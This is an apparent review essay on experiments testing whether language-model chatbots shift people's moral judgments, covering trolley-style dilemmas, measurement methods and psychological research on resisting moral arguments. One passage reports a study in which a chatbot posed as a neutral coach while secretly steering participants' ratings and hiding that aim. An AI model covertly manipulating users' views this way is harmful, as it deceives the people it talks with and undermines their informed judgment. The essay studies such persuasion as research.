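# Language Models as Moral Persuaders

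## Moral persuasion and the dispute over machines

Moral persuasion means changing someone's judgment of what is right or wrong, or what they do about it, by communicating with them. Parents, preachers and friends do this daily. Language models now do it too. These are AI systems trained to produce text, and many of them hold conversations. Psychologists have begun to test whether talking to a language model changes people's moral judgments, whether it changes them more than talking to a person does, and why. These questions are easy to confuse, but evidence on one may not answer the others.

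In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 490 people in the UK one of two dilemmas. In one, someone promises to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. The other was about a used car. Participants answered on a slider from the selfish option to the generous one. They then typed problems into a chatbot called AdviceAI (in fact OpenAI's GPT-4o) and read its advice. Finally, they saw the original dilemma again, along with the chatbot's opinion.

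Some people read an argument for taking the money, which was that the higher price was a fair market opportunity, the extra $100 could go towards education or new equipment, and the uncle would probably understand. Others read an argument for keeping the promise, which was that trust and integrity matter more than money and the uncle's gratitude would bring more joy than the cash. The researchers had generated both passages in advance but presented them as if the chatbot had just written them. When people moved the slider again, their answers shifted by an average of 18.5 points out of 100, and those who had read the selfish argument gave more selfish answers than before.

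### What can change

The slider records a verdict, a judgment about one act in one situation. People also have general inclinations, such as a tendency to put promises before profit, and attitudes to policies. Their actions may not match what they say.

A conversation can change one of these without changing the others. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved. Five minutes with a chatbot that argued for a stricter or more lenient view changed the immorality ratings. The punishment ratings changed much less, and inconsistently.

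Conversely, a model can leave the verdict entirely to the person and still change how they weigh the considerations behind it. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people who faced real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with a language model, whose instructions mentioned no particular values and told it to help them think without arguing for any value or recommending a decision. These advisers gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than advisers who only read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, so the conversation affected what people weighed at the time but hardly gave them a new inclination.

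Policy attitudes concern laws and public measures. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues measured them by asking people whether they agreed with 11 proposals, including abortion rights and compulsory organ donation. They also asked how people would vote, but this measured intentions rather than behaviour. Measuring behaviour requires observing people give something up, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) when they counted real money donated to Save the Children.

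Some writers define persuasion more narrowly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, limits it to offering reasons that a listener can inspect and reject, and distinguishes it from manipulation, which works by deceit. The wider sense suits the experiments better because researchers usually observe that a judgment changed and have to infer how.

### Deontology and utilitarianism

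Much of this research relies on one philosophical puzzle. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You are standing on a footbridge over the track, next to a stranger whose body would stop the trolley. Is it right to push him onto the track?

Utilitarianism judges acts by their total consequences for everyone's welfare. Five deaths are worse than one, so a utilitarian would push the person. Deontology holds that some acts break a moral rule and are wrong whatever good they do. In the version that comes from Immanuel Kant, it is wrong to use a human being merely as a means to an end, so one may not push someone to stop a trolley.

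Few people apply either theory consistently. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) gave 130 people in Japan the footbridge case and a variant in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley towards one person. About 65% approved of pulling the switch and 27% of pushing the stranger, though the numbers of lives saved and lost are the same in both cases. Psychologists therefore say that one person can have both a utilitarian inclination to judge acts by their total results and a deontological inclination to reject harmful acts because they break a rule.

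A single verdict cannot show how strong a person's utilitarian and deontological inclinations each are. Someone who refuses to push one person to their death to save five may feel strongly about killing, or may not care much about the five. Lyu and colleagues therefore used process dissociation, a method that estimates each inclination separately from answers to two kinds of dilemma. In ten dilemmas the harmful act produced the better overall outcome, so the theories conflicted. In the other ten it did not, and both theories condemned it. People who discussed the dilemmas with a model programmed to argue from one theory moved towards that theory, but a stronger utilitarian inclination had no detectable effect on their views of policy.

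### How researchers measure a change of mind

The obvious way to measure persuasion is to ask people for a rating before and after they hear from the persuader. Tamura and colleagues did this, showing each person a ChatGPT argument against their verdict. Afterward, 32% changed sides on the switch dilemma and 37% on the footbridge dilemma.

Those figures are hard to interpret, because everyone in the experiment read an argument before answering a second time. People's answers can shift without any argument, and on the six-point scale that Tamura and colleagues used, a step from 3 to 4 counts as a reversal. High and low ratings also tend to move back towards the middle when people give them a second time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If the argument always opposes the starting view, this drift looks like persuasion. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, some people gave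 high immorality ratings and then chatted about neutral matters such as cats and dogs. Their ratings had fallen two weeks later, though no chatbot had argued with them about the case. The same caution applies to the 18.5 points in the laptop experiment, which count movement in any direction. Better evidence of persuasion there is that people's answers diverged according to which advice they had read.

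A control group deals with the problem. Its members go through the same procedure without the persuasion, and researchers subtract whatever change they show. This comparison is fair only if the groups start out alike, so researchers assign people at random, which spreads stubborn and wavering people roughly evenly across the groups. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a non-political chat, and they rated the proposal again. Human persuaders from the general public moved people 4.7 points relative to the control group.

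Researchers usually call such a result a shift in percentage points. Simon compares a 10-point shift to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it. The same phrase can also refer to a change in the share of people who take a given side. If 10% more of the public approve of pushing the stranger, that is different from everyone approving slightly more.

Since scales differ from study to study, many authors also report Cohen's d, which expresses the gap between two averages as a fraction of how widely individual answers spread:

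d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) ÷ standard deviation

If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a 10-point gap is a Cohen's d of 0.5. Kalla (2026) reports in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that a single openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot moved attitudes on an economic policy by 0.36 standard deviations, which he equates with 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers.

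Values of d from different papers are not always directly comparable, because researchers divide by different standard deviations. Among all 47 people whom Teng and colleagues followed up, arguments for leniency lowered the immorality rating from 7.48 to 6.98 on a nine-point scale. They report a d of at least 0.83 for this change, but dividing it by the ordinary standard deviation of the ratings gives about 0.58.

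Researchers who measure many things can find something that worked and build the paper around it. Preregistration guards against this by having them put their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis in a dated public record before they collect data. Lyu and colleagues preregistered both of their experiments and disclose one departure from the plan. Tamura and colleagues did not preregister, and they rightly call their tests exploratory. They found that older people changed their minds more than younger people by one measure (p = 0.03), but the evidence was weaker by another (p = 0.08), and without a preregistered plan readers can't tell which result should count.

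### The argument on both sides

Before their experiments, Lyu and colleagues give reasons to expect a language model to be good at moral persuasion and reasons to expect it to fail. The reasons to expect success concern motives and the quality of the argument.

1. People tie their moral principles to their core values, and they resist attempts to change them.
2. They resist partly because they suspect the persuader of an ulterior motive, an aim that the message does not state.
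3. They see a language model as having no motives or agenda of its own.
4. So they can attend to the model's reasoning instead of guarding against its intentions.
5. Moral dilemmas require people to compare principles and consequences across several imagined situations, and a good persuader has to keep that reasoning coherent.
6. A model can argue from one moral theory consistently over a long exchange, develop the case systematically, and adapt its examples and replies to the listener's doubts.
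7. So its arguments should draw listeners into deeper reflection and have more effect.

The case against it runs as follows.

8. Moral judgment depends heavily on emotion and intuition, and reasoning without emotional force often fails to change it.
9. People see machines as unable to feel.
10. People tend to distrust advice from algorithms, and especially on moral matters, where they expect an adviser to understand human experience.
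11. So a model should have little influence on what people judge right or wrong.

The two cases reach different conclusions from the same premise, that people see nobody behind the words. A listener who thinks so may relax, because something with no aims has no agenda to push, or may stop paying attention, because something with no feelings has no standing to lecture anyone about morality. The premise doesn't settle which reaction is stronger, and the answer could easily differ from one listener to the next.

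Some of the premises are also less specific to machines than they appear. If reasoning rarely changes moral judgments (premise 8), then humans who rely on it, such as philosophy lecturers, will rarely change them either. This puts machines at a particular disadvantage only if human persuaders bring real feeling to the task and listeners respond to it. Similarly, consistency (premise 6) gives a model an advantage only where human persuaders are less consistent and therefore less persuasive.

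Premise 3 concerns perceived neutrality, the listener's belief that the speaker has no stake in what the listener concludes. This belief can be false, as when Teng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to act as a neutral coach, push the rating in a set direction, and never reveal that direction.

### Influence, edge and explanation

The dispute is over three claims. The first is that language models influence moral judgment at all. The second is that they have a persuasive edge, meaning they shift people more than a human persuader does on the same task. The third is that a specific feature, such as perceived neutrality, explains the result.

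An invented example shows how they come apart. Four hundred people rate how wrong it is for a nurse to tell a dying patient a comforting lie, from 0 (not wrong) to 100 (very wrong). The average is 60. A computer splits them at random into four groups of 100:

| Conversation | Average rating afterwards |
|---|---|
| Chat about holidays | 60 |
| Human volunteer defends the lie | 48 |
| Language model defends the lie | 50 |
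| Same model, but the researchers tell people that a hospital chain pays its owner to promote this view | 50 |

Suppose people who talked to the model ended up 10 points below those who chatted about holidays, and people who talked to the volunteer ended up 12 points below. The model would have influenced people, but no more than the volunteer did. Suppose also that people in the last group believed what the researchers told them and no longer thought the model neutral, yet moved just as far as the others. Perceived neutrality would then not explain the shift. A headline saying that AI changes people's moral views would be accurate, but the claim that the model persuades better than a person because it seems neutral would be wrong about both the comparison and the reason.

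In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) showed 1,269 people advice on the footbridge dilemma. When ChatGPT advised pushing and gave reasons, 70% judged it right to push, compared with 27% when it advised against. Other participants saw the same text attributed to a "moral advisor", and the figures were 75% and 18%. Removing the reasons made no significant difference under either name. The advice had a large influence, but attributing it to ChatGPT did not increase that influence. The experiment does not quite measure whether machines have a persuasive advantage over humans, since ChatGPT wrote the advice in every version and no human persuader competed with it.

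To test an explanation, researchers have to change one feature and hold the rest constant. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote every reply, but participants believed they were talking either to an AI or to another person. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Participants in pilot studies had rated AI as harder to persuade, which would make arguing with it seem pointless. The topics were matters of taste, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, so the result may not carry over to morality. Still, it offers a possible reason for AI's persuasive advantage that is not among the eleven steps. Hackenburg and colleagues instead limited a model to the message length and typing speed of trained debaters, and its 4.1-point lead over them on policy questions disappeared.

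By the same standard, the experiments of Lyu and colleagues provide evidence only about influence. They compared models with each other and with no conversation, but they did not include a human persuader or vary what people believed about the speaker's motives.

Premises can also be true without supporting the conclusion people draw from them. In an earlier experiment with the laptop and five other everyday dilemmas, Landes and colleagues told some of 189 participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a fictitious doctor of philosophy. People rated the philosopher's advice as more reliable, by 57.6 to 51.1 out of 100, which fits the distrust that premise 10 predicts. But their answers followed the advice about as closely under either name. Distrust of the machine did not stop people from following its advice, though a sample of that size could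 miss a small difference.

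## Why people resist moral arguments

Psychologists were studying why moral arguments fail long before anyone tested language models as persuaders, and both sides of the dispute over these models draw on that work. Their research on human persuaders suggests several reasons people resist moral arguments, though in some experiments the arguments worked.

### Protected values

Some people say that no economic gain could justify cutting down an old-growth forest. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) call such a value protected, meaning that its holder resists trading it for anything else, particularly money.

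Economists describe ordinary values with a rate of substitution, the amount of one good that makes up for losing a unit of another. Someone who would accept $5,000 for the loss of an acre of woodland has a rate of $5,000 per acre. When a value is protected, no sum is enough, so the rate is infinite. This makes it hard to add up costs and benefits. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) point out that if a government asks people what a forest is worth to them and a few give an infinite value, the average is infinite too.

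People with protected values about forests tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. They are less willing than others to destroy one forest to save several, and they think it wrong to buy shares in a company that destroys forests even if the purchase would make no difference to the trees. Caring a great deal about forests would not by itself explain these judgments. Baron and Spranca argue that protected values come from deontological rules about actions, so people object to taking part in the destruction as well as to its results.

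If that is right, listing the benefits of a trade-off does not answer the objection to it. Baron and Spranca also expected people to get angry at the thought of trade-offs and to deny that they are ever necessary. Baron and Leshner found some evidence of this denial when they asked 52 people to imagine being president of the United States and choosing between cuts to programs such as famine relief and medical aid to the poor. People said that a president could always avoid such a choice in 23% of cases when two protected values conflicted, compared with 12% when the values were unprotected.

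Baron and Leshner suspected that many people call a value absolute without having thought about exceptions. They asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as building a water system with pipes that contain lead. In 57% of their answers, the students called the action unacceptable however great the benefits. An interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make these actions acceptable. They succeeded about half the time, but withdrew only 10% of their absolute answers. In a later experiment, about 30 people tried to think of counterexamples for half of the items. The proportion of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% for those items, but hardly changed for the others.

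Rewording the choice may not help much either. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, described the outcomes of environmental decisions in either positive or negative terms. The wording affected people with few protected values but not those with strong ones. They also found that protected values were more often associated with a felt duty to act than with a prohibition, so the rules behind these values can require action as well as forbid it.

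### Moral conviction

The psychologist Linda Skitka uses the term moral conviction for a strong and absolute belief that something is right or wrong. She measures it by asking people how much their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs. Two people may oppose nuclear power equally strongly, one because it costs too much and the other because it wrongs future generations. Cheaper reactors could persuade the first, but the second would have to accept something that seems immoral. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) quotes Skitka's remark that supporting the alternative means being "absolutely wrong, immoral, if not evil."

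People refuse to trade away a protected value. Moral conviction should also make them resist counterarguments and social pressure, because they see the other side as mistaken about right and wrong rather than as having different tastes. In an experiment Skitka published with Nicholas Aramovich and Brad Lytle in 2012, people who opposed torture joined what looked like an online group discussion in which everyone else defended it. Those with stronger moral convictions gave way less. People who also suspect an ulterior motive have another reason to resist.

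Moral conviction may block only certain arguments. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Andrew Luttrell describes an experiment in which he gave people who favoured legalizing marijuana either a moral or a practical essay against it. He reasoned that an argument that ignores morality doesn't challenge the reasons a morally convinced person holds a view. As this reasoning predicted, people who supported legalization on moral grounds were persuaded more by the moral essay than by the practical one.

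### Intuition first, reasons second

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, gives a more radical explanation. He opens with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, feel closer afterwards, and decide to keep it secret and not do it again. Most people immediately say that this was wrong and then look for reasons. They cite the danger of inbreeding, then remember that the siblings used contraception. They predict emotional harm, though the story rules it out. Many end up saying that they can't explain why it's wrong but just know that it is. Haidt uses the term "moral dumbfounding" for keeping a moral judgment after running out of reasons for it.

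Haidt argues that if reasoning had produced people's moral judgments, losing their reasons should have made them less sure of those judgments. In his social intuitionist model, quick feelings of approval or disapproval cause moral judgments, and people usually reason afterwards to defend them.

1. Someone hears about an act and at once feels that it is right or wrong, without being aware of any steps that led there.
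2. If they need a justification, they search for arguments that support the verdict they have already reached.
3. They give these arguments to other people. When the arguments work, they do so by setting off new intuitions in the listener and not by force of logic.
4. People also take on the judgments of friends and allies directly, without hearing any reasons.
5. Occasionally someone reasons their way to a conclusion that overrides their intuition. Haidt expects this to be rare and to happen mainly when the intuition is weak.
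6. Someone thinking a situation over may come upon a second intuition that conflicts with the first, for instance by imagining themselves in another person's place.

The first four links are the core of the model, and other people change our minds through links 3 and 4. Suppose a friend tells you that Robert treated her badly. You probably side with her without weighing the evidence (link 4). If Robert is your friend too, you may each offer arguments in the hope that the other will see his behaviour differently (link 3). Haidt's example of large-scale success is Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, which used images and metaphors to make white Americans feel that segregation was unjust.

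Haidt expects moral arguments to bring two people closer together if at least one of them starts without a strong intuition. If both feel strongly and disagree, as in a debate about abortion, he expects arguments to have little effect, or even to push them further apart as each thinks up replies.

Part of Haidt's evidence for his model comes from interviews about acts that disgust people but hurt nobody, such as eating one's dead pet dog. People's discomfort at the idea of watching the act predicted their verdicts better than their beliefs about whether it was harmful. He also points to psychopaths, who can know the rules and foresee the harm they will cause without caring about it. Much of the remaining evidence concerns nonmoral judgments, and Haidt presents the model only as a plausible alternative to older theories.

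### Is dumbfounding real?

People may condemn Julie and Mark because what they did could have caused harm, a reason the interviewer has not removed. Someone who drives home drunk and hits nobody has still done wrong, because they could have hit someone. Stanley et al. (2019), in *A Reason-Based Explanation for Moral Dumbfounding*, drew people's attention to harms that acts like these could have caused but did not, and people then judged the acts more severely. People whose verdicts respond to the risk of harm have some reason for them.

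Edward Royzman and colleagues had raised a similar doubt in 2015. They excluded participants who agreed either that the act might do harm or that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself, and hardly any dumbfounded people remained. McHugh, McGann and colleagues reply in *Reasons or rationalizations* that agreeing with a reason a researcher offers doesn't show that the reason produced the judgment. When they also required participants to bring up the reason themselves, dumbfounding reappeared. This requirement may be too strict, since people can act on reasons they are bad at putting into words. Dumbfounding probably does occur, but it is stronger evidence that people are poor at reporting and defending their reasons than that they had none.

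The theory that reasons are afterthoughts can be tested directly by seeing whether thinking about reasons has any effect. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski found that it does, which counts against the theory. In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, May (2019) argues from a wider review of the science that reasoning is fundamental to moral thought and that psychologists have given emotion too much credit.

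In another well-known experiment, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene reported in 2012 that a strong argument in defence of the siblings Julie and Mark made people more accepting than a weak one did, provided they had a couple of minutes to think before answering. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the paper's findings, both of which failed. At least one of these tested the paper's other experiment, in which people solved trick questions before judging dilemmas, so the result about Julie and Mark is doubtful but not refuted.

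### How often reasons change a verdict

*Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018) asked people to choose between two options in a moral dilemma. After reading reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, participants rated how good the reasons were and chose again. People who read only opposing reasons switched more often than people who read only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. In every group, people were more likely to keep their first choice than to change it, and that choice predicted the final one far better than the reasons did. *Ineffectiveness of Rational Reasons in Changing Moral Decisions* (Ahmadi, 2019) used the same design in Iran and also found that few people changed their decision.

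Few people changed position in a follow-up on public policy. In *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019) put 3,001 Americans through nearly the same procedure, with eight reasons on each side of issues such as fracking and animal testing. Of the 1,000 people who read both sets of reasons, 85 changed position. Of the 2,001 who read one set, 208 did. Even if all 208 had read the opposing reasons, only about a fifth of the people shown those reasons would have switched.

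In the experiment by Tamura and colleagues, about a third of participants reversed their trolley verdicts. That looks high compared with the figures above, but a single step on the scale could count as a reversal. People also change their answers for no apparent reason. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, participants judged the same dilemmas three times. Those who changed their answers between the first and second rounds were more likely than others to change again in the third, and only a small proportion of the changes came from people who said that further thought or discussion had changed their mind.

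Stanley and his colleagues conclude that people judge reasons by whether they support what they already think, which would help explain why people hold on to their first answer. In the policy experiment, those who kept their position rated the reasons on their own side as better, even if they said they had based their first answer on no reasons. The 85 people who switched after reading both sides did not show this preference.

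Bias probably explains part of this, but people who rate their own side's reasons more highly aren't always biased. A pacifist has principled grounds for finding the case for drone strikes weak, and would find it weak even if she read it fairly. The study's procedure also gave reasons little chance to persuade, because participants read short points taken from interest groups and websites such as procon.org, and nobody answered their objections.

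The gold standard, the policy of tying a currency to gold, was the exception among the five issues. Reasons had by far their largest effect on this issue, and it was also the one where people most often said they had no reason for their first answer. This fits Haidt's prediction that arguments work best where feelings are weak.

### When arguments work

One way to overcome resistance is to argue from values the listener already holds. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer call this moral reframing. In experiments they published in 2015, conservatives were more favourable to universal health care after reading an argument based on purity, that uninsured people spread disease, than after reading one based on fairness. Liberals became more supportive of military spending when the argument was that the armed forces help poor people overcome inequality. People seldom think of doing this. When Feinberg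 and Willer asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, only 9% appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly than liberals do.

Moral reframing changes what people think of a policy, but there is little reason to expect it to change their values. A conservative who comes to support health insurance because it protects against infection cares no more about equality than before. Persuaders who use the technique may also have to make arguments they don't believe, and a listener who notices will wonder about their motives. If Tanner and Medin are right that strong protected values make people insensitive to framing, the technique should work least well on people who object to the act itself.

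Philosophy teachers try to change the moral view itself, which is more ambitious. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) ran an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Some students read an article on the ethics of eating meat, with an optional related video, and then discussed the subject for 50 minutes. The others did the same for charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the first group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the second. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat-ethics group and stayed at 52% in the other.

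This is strong evidence because it comes from students' lunch purchases rather than a questionnaire. In a later study with 730 students, the same researchers again found that meat purchases fell after the class. Neither result shows that the philosophical argument caused the change. The discussion also let students see what their classmates thought, which is Haidt's link 4, and the video could have affected their feelings. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* compares a moral philosophy course with other courses and finds that it did change students' views, mostly because they trusted their intuitions less. Students who deliberated more became surer of their judgments but did not change them more.

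Results on charity are mixed. In a preregistered experiment, Matthew Lindauer and colleagues (2020) gave people a version of Peter Singer's drowning-child argument. Singer argues that if you would ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in front of you, you should also give money to save one far away, because distance makes no moral difference. People who read the argument donated more than a control group. So did people who saw a picture of one child in need, and the two appeals did not differ significantly. Combining them worked no better than either alone, though the researchers had predicted it would. But in four similar experiments by Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May, a story about a child whom donations had helped raised giving by about $1 out of a possible $10, while philosophical arguments alone had little clear effect.

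### Using people's own judgments

Horne and colleagues tried to change a moral belief without giving an argument. Most people agree that when lives are at stake, you should use "whatever means necessary" to save as many as possible. Most also think it is wrong to kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. In the study, 195 people judged a series of stories, which ended with the transplant case for some and with a story unrelated to morality for the others. Everyone then rated the principle about saving the most lives from 0 to 100.

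People who had just considered the transplant case agreed with the principle less (Cohen's d = 0.79), and six hours later the gap was still 0.59. In a second experiment, people who first rated the principle hours after reading the case also agreed with it less than a control group, which makes it less likely that they were only trying to look consistent. Horne and colleagues think that people dismiss outside evidence more easily than a conflict between two of their own beliefs. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2016) similarly found that people judge more consistently when they consider two dilemmas together.

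Both effect sizes are based on only the 67 of 195 participants who returned for the second part. Those who dropped out had given similar ratings the first time, which makes bias from dropout less likely, but six hours is a short period for testing a moral belief. Some participants may not have changed their belief at all. The researchers acknowledge that people may not have had killing in mind when they read "whatever means necessary". If so, they only learned from the transplant story what they were agreeing to.

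People in the experiment kept their revulsion at the killing and weakened the general principle, as Haidt would expect. This shows that people will revise a principle to fit a strong intuition. Persuading them to give up the intuition for the sake of a principle is harder.

### What a persuader would need

Suppose that someone believes it is always wrong to pay people for their kidneys, and a persuader wants to change their mind.

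If opposition to an organ market is a protected value, figures on how many lives the market would save are unlikely to help. The persuader has to get the listener to think of an exception, perhaps by asking whether a donor could at least receive lost wages. Because an exception to one rule does not extend to the others, the persuader must repeat this for every related rule, which takes more patience than eloquence. If the obstacle is moral conviction, the persuader needs a moral argument, such as the unfairness of letting poor patients die on a waiting list, and must not seem to have bad values.

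On Haidt's account, the listener has to feel differently about the sale. A vivid description of one patient might do this, and so might learning that a friend approves. A persuader who can only reason should fail wherever feelings are strong. Whether the persuader's own lack of feelings matters is a separate question. Stanley and colleagues' work suggests that giving more reasons will achieve little unless the persuader can also find out why the listener dismisses them and respond. Horne and colleagues' method requires the persuader to know what else the listener believes in order to find a judgment that conflicts with the rule.

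These accounts also affect what we can conclude from a successful experiment. Haidt allowed that reasoning may work in studies of hypothetical, unemotional dilemmas, where people have no earlier judgment to defend and no friends or enemies involved. Many experiments with language models use dilemmas of roughly this kind, so changing people's minds about the trolley problem is an easier test for a model than changing their minds about abortion.

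## Experiments in which chatbots changed moral judgments

A person's verdict on one dilemma reveals little about how they will judge the next. In April 2026, Lyu and colleagues published two experiments testing whether talking to a language model changes the general inclinations behind such verdicts. They used process dissociation, which scores deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately.

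### How process dissociation works

Psychologists first used the method to study memory. *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) adapted it to moral judgment with ten dilemmas, each in two versions. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) describes one in which a mother carrying a child falls in front of your car, and you can avoid them only by swerving into an old woman. Swerving harms one person to save two, so deontology and utilitarianism conflict. Researchers call this version incongruent. In the congruent version, a group of children stands where the old woman was, and both theories condemn swerving.

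Other dilemmas keep the harmful act the same and shrink the benefit. In an example from *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others*, townspeople are hiding from soldiers, and a baby among them is about to cry. Smothering the baby saves the townspeople from murder in the incongruent version, but only from forced labour in the congruent one.

The method assumes that people reach each answer as follows.

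1. With probability U, concern for the total outcome decides the answer. The person then rejects the harmful act in the congruent version and accepts it in the incongruent version.
2. If concern for the outcome does not decide it, an objection to causing harm does so with probability D. The person then rejects the act in both versions.
3. If neither decides it, the person accepts the act in both versions.

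People can arrive at rejecting a congruent act through step 1 or step 2, but only step 2 leads them to reject an incongruent one:

P(reject harm, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting one equation from the other gives U, and dividing the incongruent rate by 1 − U gives D:

U = P(reject harm, congruent) − P(reject harm, incongruent)

D = P(reject harm, incongruent) ÷ (1 − U)

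A person who rejects the harmful act in nine of the ten congruent dilemmas and six of the ten incongruent ones has a U of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30 and a D of 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. A second person who rejects the act in six dilemmas of each kind has a U of 0 and a D of 0.60. A study that used only incongruent dilemmas would give both people the same score, even though the second person ignores how much good the harm would do.

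Conway reports in *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments* that people with more psychopathic traits approve of more sacrifices, which makes them look utilitarian. Their separate scores show that they object less to harm and are no more concerned about the total outcome.

The formula for D fails for a perfect utilitarian, who rejects every congruent act and no incongruent ones. Their U is 1, so D is zero divided by zero. Because outcomes decide all their answers, none can show whether they also mind breaking a rule. Researchers have to drop such people, and Lyu and colleagues dropped one from their first experiment and four from their second. The utilitarian model may have completely persuaded some of them, in which case dropping them makes it look slightly less effective than it was.

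There is good evidence that the two scores measure different things. Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a second mental task lowered U but not D, while encouraging empathy raised D but not U. But Ludwig and colleagues point out that D is harder to interpret than U. It may reflect revulsion at harming someone or a principle the person consciously applies, so a higher D does not show that someone has adopted Kantian ethics.

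### Two models with opposite principles

Lyu and colleagues' first experiment had three sessions. In the first, people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with a language model and then gave a final judgment on it. A random half used a model programmed with deontological principles, and the rest used one programmed with utilitarian principles. Two weeks after that, they judged the same 20 alone again.

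Each model argued from one theory throughout, whereas ordinary ChatGPT had given contradictory advice on such dilemmas in earlier experiments. The conversations were short, averaging two to three exchanges per dilemma, or about 49 per participant.

Of the 160 people who started, 124 remained in the analysis, mostly because others missed a session. Their average scores were:

| Group and inclination | Before | With the model | Two weeks later |
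|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological model: deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological model: utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian model: deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian model: utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

These must be standardised scores, since raw D cannot be negative. Zero is roughly the average across all participants and sessions, and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

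Standardised scores don't show how many answers people changed. *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* reports a standard deviation of 0.28 for raw U in a different sample. If U varied about as much among Lyu and colleagues' participants, the utilitarian model raised it by roughly 0.24. Changing two or three answers on the ten incongruent dilemmas could produce that rise. This is a considerable effect for a few messages per dilemma, but well short of converting participants to utilitarianism.

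The experiment had no control group without a chatbot. People who judge the same dilemmas three times may change their answers even without a chatbot, so the change within each group is weak evidence. The comparison between the groups is much stronger evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to a model and the groups began with nearly equal scores. While they were talking to the models, the groups differed by 0.90 in deontological inclination and 0.94 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.52 and 0.77.

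The models therefore pushed people in different directions, and some of the difference outlasted the conversations. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, which is fair for the utilitarian scores, but the deontological gap shrank by about two fifths. Without a control group, there is also no way to tell how far either model moved people from where they would otherwise have been.

Another problem with the follow-up is that people had already discussed and answered every dilemma in it. Someone who remembers deciding that it was right to smother the baby may just give the same answer again. Lyu and colleagues argue that people had internalised the models' arguments, because the effect survived when no model was present. The chatbot's absence does make it unlikely that people were just being agreeable to it, but they could still have been repeating their earlier answers. New dilemmas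 in the last session would have been a better test.

A thesis from the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), adds some evidence that such changes last. People talked to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, about free trade or legal kidney markets. Utilitarian, deontological, emotional and narrative arguments all changed their attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained after a week. Here too, though, the questions were about the subject people had discussed.

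### The second experiment and the control group

In their second experiment, Lyu and colleagues analysed the answers of 274 Americans. Some judged the 20 dilemmas after discussing them with one of the two models, while a control group judged them alone.

People who talked to the deontological model scored higher than the control group on deontological inclination (Cohen's d = 0.77) and lower on utilitarian inclination (d = −0.75). The utilitarian model raised utilitarian inclination (d = 0.67) but had no detectable effect on deontological inclination. The comparison with a control group makes this the best evidence in either experiment that the models influenced moral judgment.

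However, the control group did not discuss the dilemmas with anyone. Talking about a dilemma makes people think about their reasons, and *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* suggests that this alone could strengthen deontological judgments. Reflection probably doesn't explain the result, because people who discussed the dilemmas with the utilitarian model became no more deontological, although the utilitarian arguments might have cancelled out its effect. A chatbot that discussed each dilemma without taking sides would have been a fairer comparison.

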